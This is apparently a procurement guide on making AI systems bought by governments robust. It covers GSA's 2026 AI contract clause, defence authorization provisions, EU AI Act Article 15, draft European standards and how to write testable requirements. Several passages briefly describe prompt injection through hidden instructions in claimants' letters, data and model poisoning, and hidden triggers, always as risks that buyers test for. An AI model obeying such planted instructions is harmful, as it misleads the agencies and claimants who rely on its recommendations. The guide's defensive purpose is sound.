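A contract term requiring truthfulness overlaps with accuracy, and a model card can reveal known weaknesses, but neither establishes robustness. A model could answer history questions truthfully and without slant, then obey an instruction hidden in an applicant's letter. It could also answer a clearly worded question correctly but get the same question wrong when it contains spelling mistakes. A buyer can use the documents required by M-26-04 to develop test questions, but should not accept compliance with the memo's principles as a test result.

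### How GSA's clause changed

GSA's clause is numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, after the agency's acquisition regulation. Three versions circulated under that number in 2026, and they differ so much that an undated summary is risky to use.

The first public version of GSA's AI contract terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" of any kind. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), it would have allowed only American AI systems and required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of award, every AI system they used and to report security incidents within 72 hours. The government could have tested systems for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without revealing its methods. GSA had planned to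 apply the terms to its Schedules, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (Howard, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reported that GSA then delayed the terms and extended the comment period to 3 April.

GSA published a substantially rewritten draft on 17 June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) gives its new title as *Basic Safeguarding of Data Within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which reflects the clause's narrowing to language models and its new focus on data. Its duties would flow down the whole supply chain, to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that a preference for models from US companies replaced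 the ban on foreign components. The draft also introduced a cap on what contractors would pay for decommissioning, and a right to written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. It kept unannounced government tests, and Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* describes a right to run them with benchmarks that the contractor would not see in advance.

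The March draft would have covered fraud detectors, image classifiers and risk scores, all of which can perform much worse under distribution shift. The later versions were narrowed to language models, so they do not help agencies that buy those systems unless the product also contains a language model.

After another round of comments and a listening session in July, GSA issued the final wording at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulations for a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the wording at once and that it would take effect on 19 October 2026. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a rulemaking, which will include another public comment period. The wording may change again, so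 a contract should identify the version it incorporates.

### The GSA clause in force since 19 October 2026

The clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, AI agent or similar product in which the language model is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. Such products include document and productivity tools with a built-in language model, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause is automatically removed from a contract if the contractor uses a model only in its own internal systems, or if the government neither needs nor uses the product's language-model features and those features process no government data.

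Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but do not have to. GSA planned to add it to the Schedules in a contract update on 6 November 2026. An agency ordering from an older contract should therefore check that the contract includes the clause. An agency that buys outside GSA's contracts will usually have to write equivalent terms itself.

Once the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking. This is valuable for testing because commercial terms can restrict benchmarking or let the supplier change the service at any time. Agency staff may accept such terms without a contracting officer seeing them.

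#### Notice of harmful changes

The contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs, weakens its safety guardrails or behavioural limits, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the negative effects found. The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after the agency's users have felt the effects, and a contractor that does little testing will identify few such changes.

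The wording covers changes for the worse. An update can raise a model's average performance but still disrupt a buyer's settings, as Epic's did, or worsen results for a small group. A supplier that improved a language model in this way might see no reason to send a seven-day notice. Agencies should also require suppliers to report every change of model version or configuration, even if the supplier thinks it harmless.

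The clause sets a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting material violations of its terms. This helps with problems such as mishandled data, but a model can perform badly without anyone violating the clause.

#### Access to the successor model

Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This overlap lets the agency run the same cases through both models and compare the results before the change. The requirement is the most useful part of the clause for robustness because it applies to replacements that the supplier considers improvements.

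Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" is weaker than a promise of access. The duty is weaker still when another company controls the retirement date. The contractor then has to pass on that company's notice within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. This exception will often matter because many contractors build on models they do not own. In Zava's example, Anthropic retired a model on 30 November 2026 after 61 days' notice. If an integrator had passed on that notice promptly, its customer would still have had most of the 61 days. But a contractor cannot lengthen a shorter notice period, so an agency with a critical service needs to know the model developer's usual practice before it buys.

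#### The right to test and to suspend

The government may run its own automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and for any other factors it chooses, which can include robustness. An agency could send the benefits assistant misspelt letters, damaged scans and applications containing hidden instructions, and measure how its recommendations change.

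Zava explains that the testing right covers the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide tools and interfaces for the tests. The same model can behave differently with a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request), document store or filter, so a test on the developer's public version could miss a fault in the installed product. An agency should try out the testing tools and interfaces before award, while it can still choose a supplier whose interface works.

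The clause sets no minimum score for the model. On performance, the contractor must only make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users ask for facts or analysis, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Will notes that GSA removed the list of unbiased AI principles, but the contractor must still supply documents and testing methods tied to them on request. A supplier whose model handles letters with spelling mistakes badly could plausibly argue that it has made reasonable efforts. To reject the model on that ground, an agency needs a measurable requirement in its own statement of work.

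The government can suspend use of the model "at any time". This is broader than the June draft, which allowed suspension for performance problems until the contractor had dealt with them. An agency can act on a worrying result without first proving a breach. The right is much less useful to an office with no other way to process applications, because the office may keep a faulty system running to avoid a backlog.

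#### Decommissioning costs and subcontractors

If the government terminates for cause, the contractor can be liable for the cost of decommissioning the model, but only up to 25 per cent of the value of the affected task or delivery order. On a $2 million order, the limit is $500,000, so if removing the model and restoring the old process costs $800,000, the agency pays at least $300,000. This liability does not refund the agency for poor results, so an agency that wants payment to depend on performance has to arrange that separately.

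The flow-down requirement is narrower than in the June draft and now applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data in connection with designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the model. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that contractors must show compliance through flow-down terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of their checks.

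Nvidia, the chip maker, had argued in its comments that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is sensible for confidentiality, because a company that never receives government data cannot leak it, but the same reasoning does not hold for robustness. Suppose a contractor downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public but whose training data and code are not, and runs it on its own servers. The clause does not apply to the developer, which handles no government data, although any poisoned documents would have entered the model in the developer's training runs. The contractor may know no more about those documents than the agency does.

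The clause's exceptions for open models do not solve this. GSA does not require contractors to pass down its terms on foreign origin and control for "fully open" models, whose architecture, parameters, code and data are published, or for open-source components. Open-weight models are not exempt. These terms concern who controls a model, and a model from an approved country can still fail on the agency's inputs. The agency should ask the contractor to obtain evidence about how the model was trained, or to test the model more heavily if the developer will not supply any.

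#### Records from agents and deletion at the end

For AI agents, the contractor must make available, through a documented interface, a summary of the intermediate actions, retrieved sources and choices of model that the system records. If an agent sends a payment after reading a hostile letter, this summary may show that the letter was among its sources and what the agent did next. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary also covers only what the system records, and the clause allows a contractor that lacks a required capability at award to develop it on a best-effort basis. Zava suggests pulling a sample summary during a pilot, which takes little effort and would show early what is missing.

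When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned model weights and search indexes, and document the deletion, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that wants to run a final robustness test, or keep a fine-tuned model to compare with its replacement, must give that direction before deletion starts.

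### Additional rules for defence buyers

M-25-21 covers the Defense Department's ordinary AI uses, such as screening job applicants, but not AI inside national security systems, which include weapons. Three provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, fill part of this gap. Each places a duty on the Secretary of Defense and affects suppliers only through later policies and contract terms.

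Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The department also had to report to Congress by 31 August 2026. The policy must cover the whole life of a system and address threats that include model tampering, prompt injection and supply chain attacks. The section is therefore relevant to robustness where an attacker causes the failure, but it is much less useful for a logistics model whose forecasts worsen because supply routes have changed.

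Section 1513 deals with purchasing more directly by requiring the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover risks such as data poisoning, adversarial tampering and theft, and the department must then write it into the defence acquisition rules so that it binds contractors. The department had to give Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026. Contracting officers have no clause to enforce under section 1513 until the acquisition rules contain the new terms.

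Section 1533 comes closest to a performance requirement. It provides for a cross-functional team, to be set up by 1 June 2026, to assess the department's AI models. The team must produce a standard assessment framework by 1 June 2027, with standards for performance, testing and security, and the department must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The framework could eventually contain robustness thresholds. A program office buying in the meantime should write its own thresholds and word the contract so that it can adopt the department's later.

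The 2026 statutory deadlines have all passed, but that does not by itself add terms to a contract. Before telling a supplier that a policy or acquisition clause applies, a defence buyer should ask for the issued policy and the clause number. The Pentagon's October 2026 memo needs the same check, because a departmental memo applies to suppliers only through a solicitation or contract.

Congress may go further with a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that combines a $100 million threshold with 90-day certifications. The bill is not law, so a contracting officer cannot use it to require the certifications. Even if it passes, buyers will need their own performance limits, because the dollar threshold does not measure how well a system works.

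### Which rules require robustness

The table sorts the rules by what they give a buyer who wants a robust system.

| Rule | Robustness threshold | Means to test or monitor | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | None; the agency decides what is "appropriate" | Duty on the agency to test, monitor and stop | Risk from high-impact uses |
| M-25-22 | None | Contract terms for evaluation and monitoring | Purchasing, data and supplier dependence |
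| M-26-04 | None | Documents from the supplier | Truthfulness and neutrality |
| GSAR 552.239-7001 | None | Right to test; notice of harmful changes; access to successors | Government data in language models |
| Section 1512 | None | Security policy for the department | Security |
| Section 1513 | None | Security terms, once in the acquisition rules | Security |
| Section 1533 | None yet; framework due June 2027 | Departmental assessment of models | Performance and oversight |

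M-25-21 and GSA's clause work best together. The memorandum requires an agency to test a high-impact system but gives the agency no rights against the supplier. The clause provides many of those rights for language models. For the benefits assistant, an agency can cite M-25-21 to justify the time and money for testing, and use the clause to get access to the installed product and compare it with its successor. The order should state which inputs the assistant must handle, how many errors the agency will tolerate and what happens if the assistant exceeds that limit.

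An agency buying a fraud detector or a medical risk score that does not use a language model has the same duty to test if the use is high-impact. GSA's clause does not cover these systems, so the agency has to negotiate its own terms for test access, notice of updates and a period of parallel running. GSA's clause is a reasonable model for those terms, provided the agency replaces "reasonable efforts" with a firm duty wherever the supplier will agree to one.

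## Meeting European law and its draft standards

The EU's AI Act goes further than the US rules in one respect, by placing a duty of robustness on the company that provides a high-risk system. However, the duty contains no numbers and does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the European standard that should explain how to meet it is still at the project stage. For now, a public body buying a system in the EU has to write most of the Act's robustness duties into its own contract.

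### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that normally qualify, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so an assistant that recommends whether to grant a benefits application would usually be high-risk. A speech recogniser on the benefits office's telephone line probably would not be, even though a transcription error could cause a caller to lose money. The Act would then leave the buyer to set the recogniser's robustness requirements.

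**Paragraph 1** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the lifecycle. The provider initially judges what level is appropriate. The consistency requirement is more useful to a buyer, because a system that performs well at delivery and then drifts may breach it.

**Paragraph 2** tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It gives suppliers nothing to do.

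Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 extends this to robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions must state the levels that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. If a provider knows that its fracture classifier raises more false alarms on older patients, it should disclose this in the instructions. A buyer can compare this information with its operating envelope before signing.

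**Paragraph 4** contains the main robustness duty. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those from people or other systems. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans. For example, a benefits assistant that receives an unreadable scan could pass the case to a caseworker instead of guessing. The paragraph does not mention distribution shift or drift by name. A change in applicants' behaviour arguably counts as an inconsistency in the surroundings, but a buyer who cares about it should name it in the contract.

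The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Suppose a fraud detector sends most inspectors to one district. They find more fraud there, partly because they look there more, and the detector learns from their findings and sends even more inspectors. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, which here might mean inspecting some randomly chosen claims in other districts. The wording may not cover a model that the supplier freezes and retrains once a year, although the retraining data can contain the same loop.

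**Paragraph 5** requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A supplier that builds on another company's model therefore cannot ignore the risk that it contains a hidden trigger. A letter containing hidden instructions also fits the description of an adversarial input. Nobody can reliably stop such letters from working, so a sensible reading of the duty is that providers must also limit the damage they can do.

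### Which duties fall on the supplier and which on the buyer

The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In most purchases the supplier is the provider and the buyer is the deployer, but a buyer can become both. A ministry that commissions a benefits assistant and launches it under the ministry's name fits the definition of a provider. So does a buyer that substantially modifies a high-risk system. The contract should state who the provider is, because most of the duties below depend on it.

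| Article | Stage | Duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Whole lifecycle | Manage risks, and test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | Provider |
| 10 | Data collection | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training, validation and testing | Provider |
| 12 | Development | Build in automatic logging | Provider |
| 15 | Development onwards | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider |
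| 17 | Whole lifecycle | Run a quality management system that covers testing, data, changes and monitoring | Provider |
| 26 | Operation | Follow the instructions, look after the inputs, monitor the system and keep logs | Deployer |
| 72 | Operation | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Provider |

The Act sets no pass mark for high-risk systems, but Article 9, unlike Article 15, requires providers to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Every provider must therefore have its own pass mark, and a buyer can ask for it before awarding the contract. If the benefits assistant's provider accepted errors on one in ten handwritten applications, the office can decide whether that rate is acceptable.

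Article 10 requires the provider's data to reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system. This helps the buyer of a finished model, because a supplier that trained its assistant on one country's benefit claims should be able to explain why those data suit another country.

Under Article 26, a deployer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. A faulty database join on the buyer's side would therefore probably be the buyer's responsibility, whatever the contract says about the model. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short for a benefits office, where an appeal can begin months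 after the decision and take even longer to resolve.

The provider's monitoring under Article 72 relies partly on data from deployers. If an office never reports which recommendations its caseworkers overruled, the provider has little to analyse. The contract should specify what data the office will send, how often it will send it, and what analysis it will get in return. None of these articles requires a final robustness test when the office retires the system.

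### When the duties apply

The Act originally applied these duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them. It was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation attributes the heavy compliance burden partly to the late preparation of standards and partly to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

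The new Article 113, as another law firm summarises it in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products that other EU safety laws regulate, which include many medical devices

These dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 9, 10, 12, 15, 17 and 26. Article 72 is in a later chapter, but it should have little practical effect before the same dates because the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. The rest of the Act largely kept its general application date of 2 August 2026, according to a timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank. The timeline also lists guidance that the Commission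 still has to issue on risk management, quality management and post-market monitoring.

For medical and other regulated products, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. A hospital should therefore check whether any such limit applies to its device before relying on Article 15.

The Act generally applies to systems already on the market only if the provider significantly changes their design after the cut-off, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the cut-off has moved with the new dates. The 2024 text also set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities, but a public buyer should check the amended Article 111 before relying on that date. An office that buys a benefits assistant in autumn 2027 could run it for years before Article 15 applies, unless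 the contract requires the supplier to meet Article 15 from acceptance.

### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

The Commission starts the process by requesting standards from the European standards bodies. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National standards bodies then comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry. Once CEN and CENELEC have published the standard, the Commission assesses whether it reflects the Act and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal. Until then, a supplier that follows the standard gets no legal presumption of conformity from it.

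Once a standard is cited, the presumption of conformity places the burden of proof on public authorities, which must show that a system does not conform, according to the European Commission. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then demonstrate compliance another way. An annex to each standard lists the legal requirements it covers. The presumption does not affect the buyer's contract, so an office can reject a system that fails the agreed acceptance test even if the authorities presume it to be lawful.

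Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own conformity before sale, with no outside check. Some biometric systems are an exception. A CE mark on a benefits assistant would therefore reflect the supplier's own conclusion, and a buyer should ask for the test results behind it.

### Where each standard stands

| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
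| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 | Yes, for what it covers |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft at public enquiry, May 2026 | No |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft at public enquiry, May 2026 | No |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, July 2026 | No |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development, July 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft at public enquiry, 28 May 2026 | No |
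| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft with a date of January 2027 | No |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft with a date of September 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project since 4 August 2026, no draft on the register | No |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project since 4 August 2026, no draft on the register | No |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, which covers quality management, on 30 July. The Commission cited it in October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission had asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires.

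The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, describes quality as "compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" that apply to providers. Neither conformity with the standard nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a product is robust. Conformity is still useful to a buyer because the draft has clauses on validation, suppliers, changes to the system and post-market monitoring, and a supplier that follows it should have records on all four.

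The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It includes clauses on test plans and on testing in real-world conditions. Once finished, it should make it easier for a buyer to find out what limit a supplier chose and why, but it will not show whether that limit suits benefit applicants.

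CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard that supports Article 15(5), is the closest of the available drafts to a robustness standard. It has separate clauses on data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial attacks, and each follows the Act's sequence from prevention to control. It also covers adversarial testing, acceptance criteria and the points in the lifecycle that should trigger a test. Its clause on threats to generative AI is only about a page long, so buyers of language models will need to add their own tests. It does not cover failures that involve no attacker, such as drift.

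It is harder to tell how far along the two dataset standards are. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists both as under development in July, but it gives the same label to drafts that had already reached public enquiry.

The logging draft in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* is more concrete. Events worth recording include changes in prediction accuracy and data quality, which are early signs of drift. Logs should also let an authority or provider verify that the system in operation matched the version the provider put on the market. Where harm is irreversible, logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm, which could be well beyond the Act's six-month minimum. A buyer can put the same retention rule in its contract now.

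#### What happened to the combined draft on accuracy and robustness

The prEN 18229 series once had two parts. Part 1 was "Logging, transparency and human oversight", a title the risk management draft still uses. Part 2 was to cover accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 has since divided these subjects among five parts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* confirms that Part 2 is now about transparency. Accuracy and robustness are now Parts 4 and 5.

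The German standards body's register could easily mislead a buyer. In DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry for Part 2 keeps the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes a standard on transparency. The draft it offers is dated January 2027. Someone who cited "prEN 18229-2" in a tender to secure robustness would almost certainly be citing a transparency standard. DIN has separate entries for accuracy, as Part 4, and robustness, as Part 5. Both give a starting date of 4 August 2026, and neither lists a draft. JTC 21 may be reusing text from the combined document, but the registers do not show this either way.

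In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The robustness standard looks certain to miss that target. The quality management standard took about a year to get from its enquiry draft to the Official Journal. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to enter public enquiry about now to be cited there by 2 December 2027. The logging standard is moving more slowly. Its publication is planned for 30 May 2027, a year after its enquiry draft, and the Commission's assessment comes after that.

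If no robustness standard is ready in December 2027, providers of Annex III systems will still have to meet Article 15 and will have to justify their own methods. The Commission could fill the gap with "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself when standards are not ready. In October it proposed clarifying when it may use them, as part of a plan to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal is not yet law.

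### The dispute over private standard-setting

Article 15 leaves so much open that whoever writes the standards will largely decide what it means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards, citing rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that treat them as part of EU law. The group wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, and to make consultants name their clients.

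In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private activity that works by consensus, with public control at the start and end of the process. The Commission decides what to request and whether to cite the result. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after citation. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts.

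CEN and CENELEC also defend the process as inclusive, and their consumer partner ANEC supports that claim for one standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts contributed to the standard from the beginning. This is good evidence that consumers had a voice, but it does not show how much influence they had compared with suppliers.

The critics have the better case on disclosure. The Commission told the campaign group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so it is hard to see how it could check whether the membership was balanced. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but this safeguard is mainly a legal one. It says it ensures that standards match the law and is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". A standard with a weak robustness test could therefore pass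 its review if it addressed every legal requirement.

Rushing the standards has made the problem worse. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a plan for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft passes the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. They call the measure exceptional and point out that the enquiry stays open to everyone. But a hospital could report a gap in a draft and the standard could still be published without fixing it. The Commission has agreed to assess each draft before the enquiry as an added check, according to the trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

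On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) largely favoured more openness. The outcome matters to public buyers because they can comment on draft standards through their national standards bodies, and they know better than most suppliers how systems fail in a benefits office or on a hospital ward.

### The EU model contractual clauses

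The EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement give public buyers ready-made wording for many of the Act's duties. A Commission-supported community of public buyers published the current set in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary, and a buyer can put them into a contract before the Act's postponed dates arrive.

The full version is for high-risk systems and follows the Act closely, with terms on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, quality management and conformity assessment. The light version is for other systems that may still affect people's safety or rights. It omits duties that make sense only under the high-risk rules, such as the conformity assessment, and buyers can adapt it to the level of risk. The benefits assistant would need the full version, and the speech recogniser could use the light one.

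The clauses follow Article 15's approach to robustness. The supplier must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout the system's life. The parties use annexes to specify the accuracy levels and metrics, and the measures the supplier will take to keep the system robust and secure. If the buyer leaves those annexes blank or copies in the supplier's brochure, the contract is hardly more precise than the Act.

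A buyer needs to fill in at least:

- the system's intended purpose, which should include the operating envelope
- the datasets, and who may use them
- the accuracy levels and how to measure them
- the robustness and security measures
- the arrangements for human oversight and transparency

The weakest point is the annex on robustness, which calls for measures without specifying the results they must achieve. A supplier could promise to filter incoming letters for hidden instructions and keep that promise with a filter that rarely works. The office should therefore add a limit, for example on how often a hidden instruction may change the assistant's recommendation in an agreed set of test letters.

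The clauses also leave acceptance, payment, liability and intellectual property to the main agreement, so a supplier that misses a robustness level set in an annex faces no agreed consequence unless the buyer links that level to an acceptance test and a remedy. The March 2025 set predates the Digital Omnibus, so a lawyer should check its references to the Act.

### What a tender can cite now

A buyer can cite Article 15 itself. The tender should require the supplier to meet paragraphs 1, 4 and 5 from acceptance, regardless of when the law applies to the product. It should also ask for the information that Article 13 requires in the instructions for use, and for the test thresholds that Article 9 requires. A supplier that plans to sell the system in the EU after 2027 will have to do all of this anyway, so the buyer should ask any supplier that refuses to explain why.

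The tender can cite EN 18286:2026 for the supplier's processes. EU procurement law generally requires the words "or equivalent" after a reference to a standard, so a supplier may show that another quality management system achieves the same result. Citing the standard gets the buyer evidence of how the supplier handles testing, changes and monitoring.

The draft European standards, like ISO's robustness draft, can change without notice, so a tender that cites prEN 18282 should call it a draft and give its date, May 2026. Buyers are usually safer using the draft as a checklist and describing the required poisoning and adversarial tests in their own words, because the requirement then stays the same when the draft changes. ETSI EN 304 223, which is already a finished standard, can support the security terms.

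The best available references for robustness without an attacker concern test methods. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* lists a European technical report on existing ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the same subject. A technical report gives background but sets no requirements, so the buyer still has to choose the test method and the limit the system must meet. Procurement law allows buyers to specify performance directly, and for now a measurable limit tested on the buyer's own data is more useful than citing any of these documents.

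A long contract should also cover what happens when the robustness standard arrives. It could require the supplier to compare its product with the standard within, say, six months of the standard's citation in the Official Journal, report any gaps, and propose a date for closing them. The parties should agree in advance who pays. The clause should state that the new standard cannot loosen a limit already in the contract, because a supplier might otherwise argue that meeting a weaker standard is enough.

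## Writing a robustness requirement that can be tested

Suppose a benefits agency is buying software that reads scanned letters from claimants and flags the urgent ones, so that staff see an eviction notice before a change of address. The agency's first draft of the contract requires that "the system shall be robust and maintain high accuracy under all reasonable operating conditions". Every bidder can agree to that. If the software later misses urgent letters that arrived by fax, the supplier can argue that faxes are not a reasonable condition, or that 80 per cent is high accuracy, and the agency will find little in the contract to counter either argument.

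A requirement that the agency can test has five parts:

1. an operating envelope, which states the inputs, users and conditions the system must handle
2. named disturbances, such as poor scans, that the system must withstand within the envelope
3. a metric, which turns the test results into a number
4. a threshold that the number must reach
5. a confidence level, which states how sure the agency must be of the result when it has tested only a sample

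The agency's managers want at least 95 per cent accuracy on clean scans, a drop of at most 3 percentage points on poor scans, and at least 90 per cent accuracy in every language group. These figures are only the thresholds, and until the agency writes the other four parts of the requirement, the supplier can decide what counts as a poor scan and what accuracy means.

### Setting the operating envelope

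Vehicle and aircraft engineers have more practice at this than most public buyers. They call the envelope an operational design domain, and ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) standardises how to describe one for automated driving. A self-driving shuttle's domain might include wet roads in daylight at up to 40 kilometres an hour and exclude snow.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, makes defining the envelope one step in a longer process. Engineers first use older vehicle safety standards to work out which failures could hurt someone. They then derive requirements for the AI component, which includes refining the definition of the inputs it may receive and designing metrics and thresholds. ISO supplies no ready-made limits because the uses of AI in vehicles vary so widely. A benefits agency can work in the same order, first asking what happens to a claimant whose eviction notice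 waits a week and then deciding how many such letters the software may miss.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the operating conditions of the whole system separately from those of its machine-learning component, which can be narrower. For the benefits agency, the whole system is the mail room, which has to deal with every letter that arrives. The software may handle only some of the letters, provided that staff read the rest. If the benefits agency writes down both sets of conditions, it will see which letters staff have to read, such as those in Somali.

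In its 2024 guidance, EASA expects developers to set a range for each parameter, including sensor qualities such as a camera's brightness and blur. One range may depend on another. Developers should look for edge cases, where one parameter is near its limit, and corner cases, where several are. Specialists should then review the ranges. In a benefits agency, these should be the staff who open the mail. EASA (2026) consulted on a new version of the guidance until 12 August. In a paper for a conference in September, EASA suggested questions that aviation authorities can ask applicants. Most tenders would be better if they included one of these questions, "What should the system not be used for?"

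A useful envelope describes things that someone can measure. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on neural networks from ISO (2023), gives the example of a face-capture system that needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70 per cent of the face visible. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes writing such limits as a table, which also suits a tender. The agency's table could look like this:

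| Attribute | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Typed or handwritten letters of up to 10 pages | Forms, identity documents, photographs of objects |
| Language | English, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese | Any other language |
| Clean scan | At least 300 dots per inch, tilted by at most 2 degrees, all text visible | Not applicable |
| Poor scan | 100 to 299 dots per inch, or a tilt of 2 to 10 degrees, or marks over at most 5 per cent of the text, if a caseworker can still read the letter | Anything worse |

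Suppliers will probably ask to exclude handwriting, which is harder to read than print. The agency should resist unless it has staff to read handwritten letters, because a claimant who has just lost a home may well write by hand. The software should refer any letter the requirement does not cover to staff, and the agency can test separately how often it does so.

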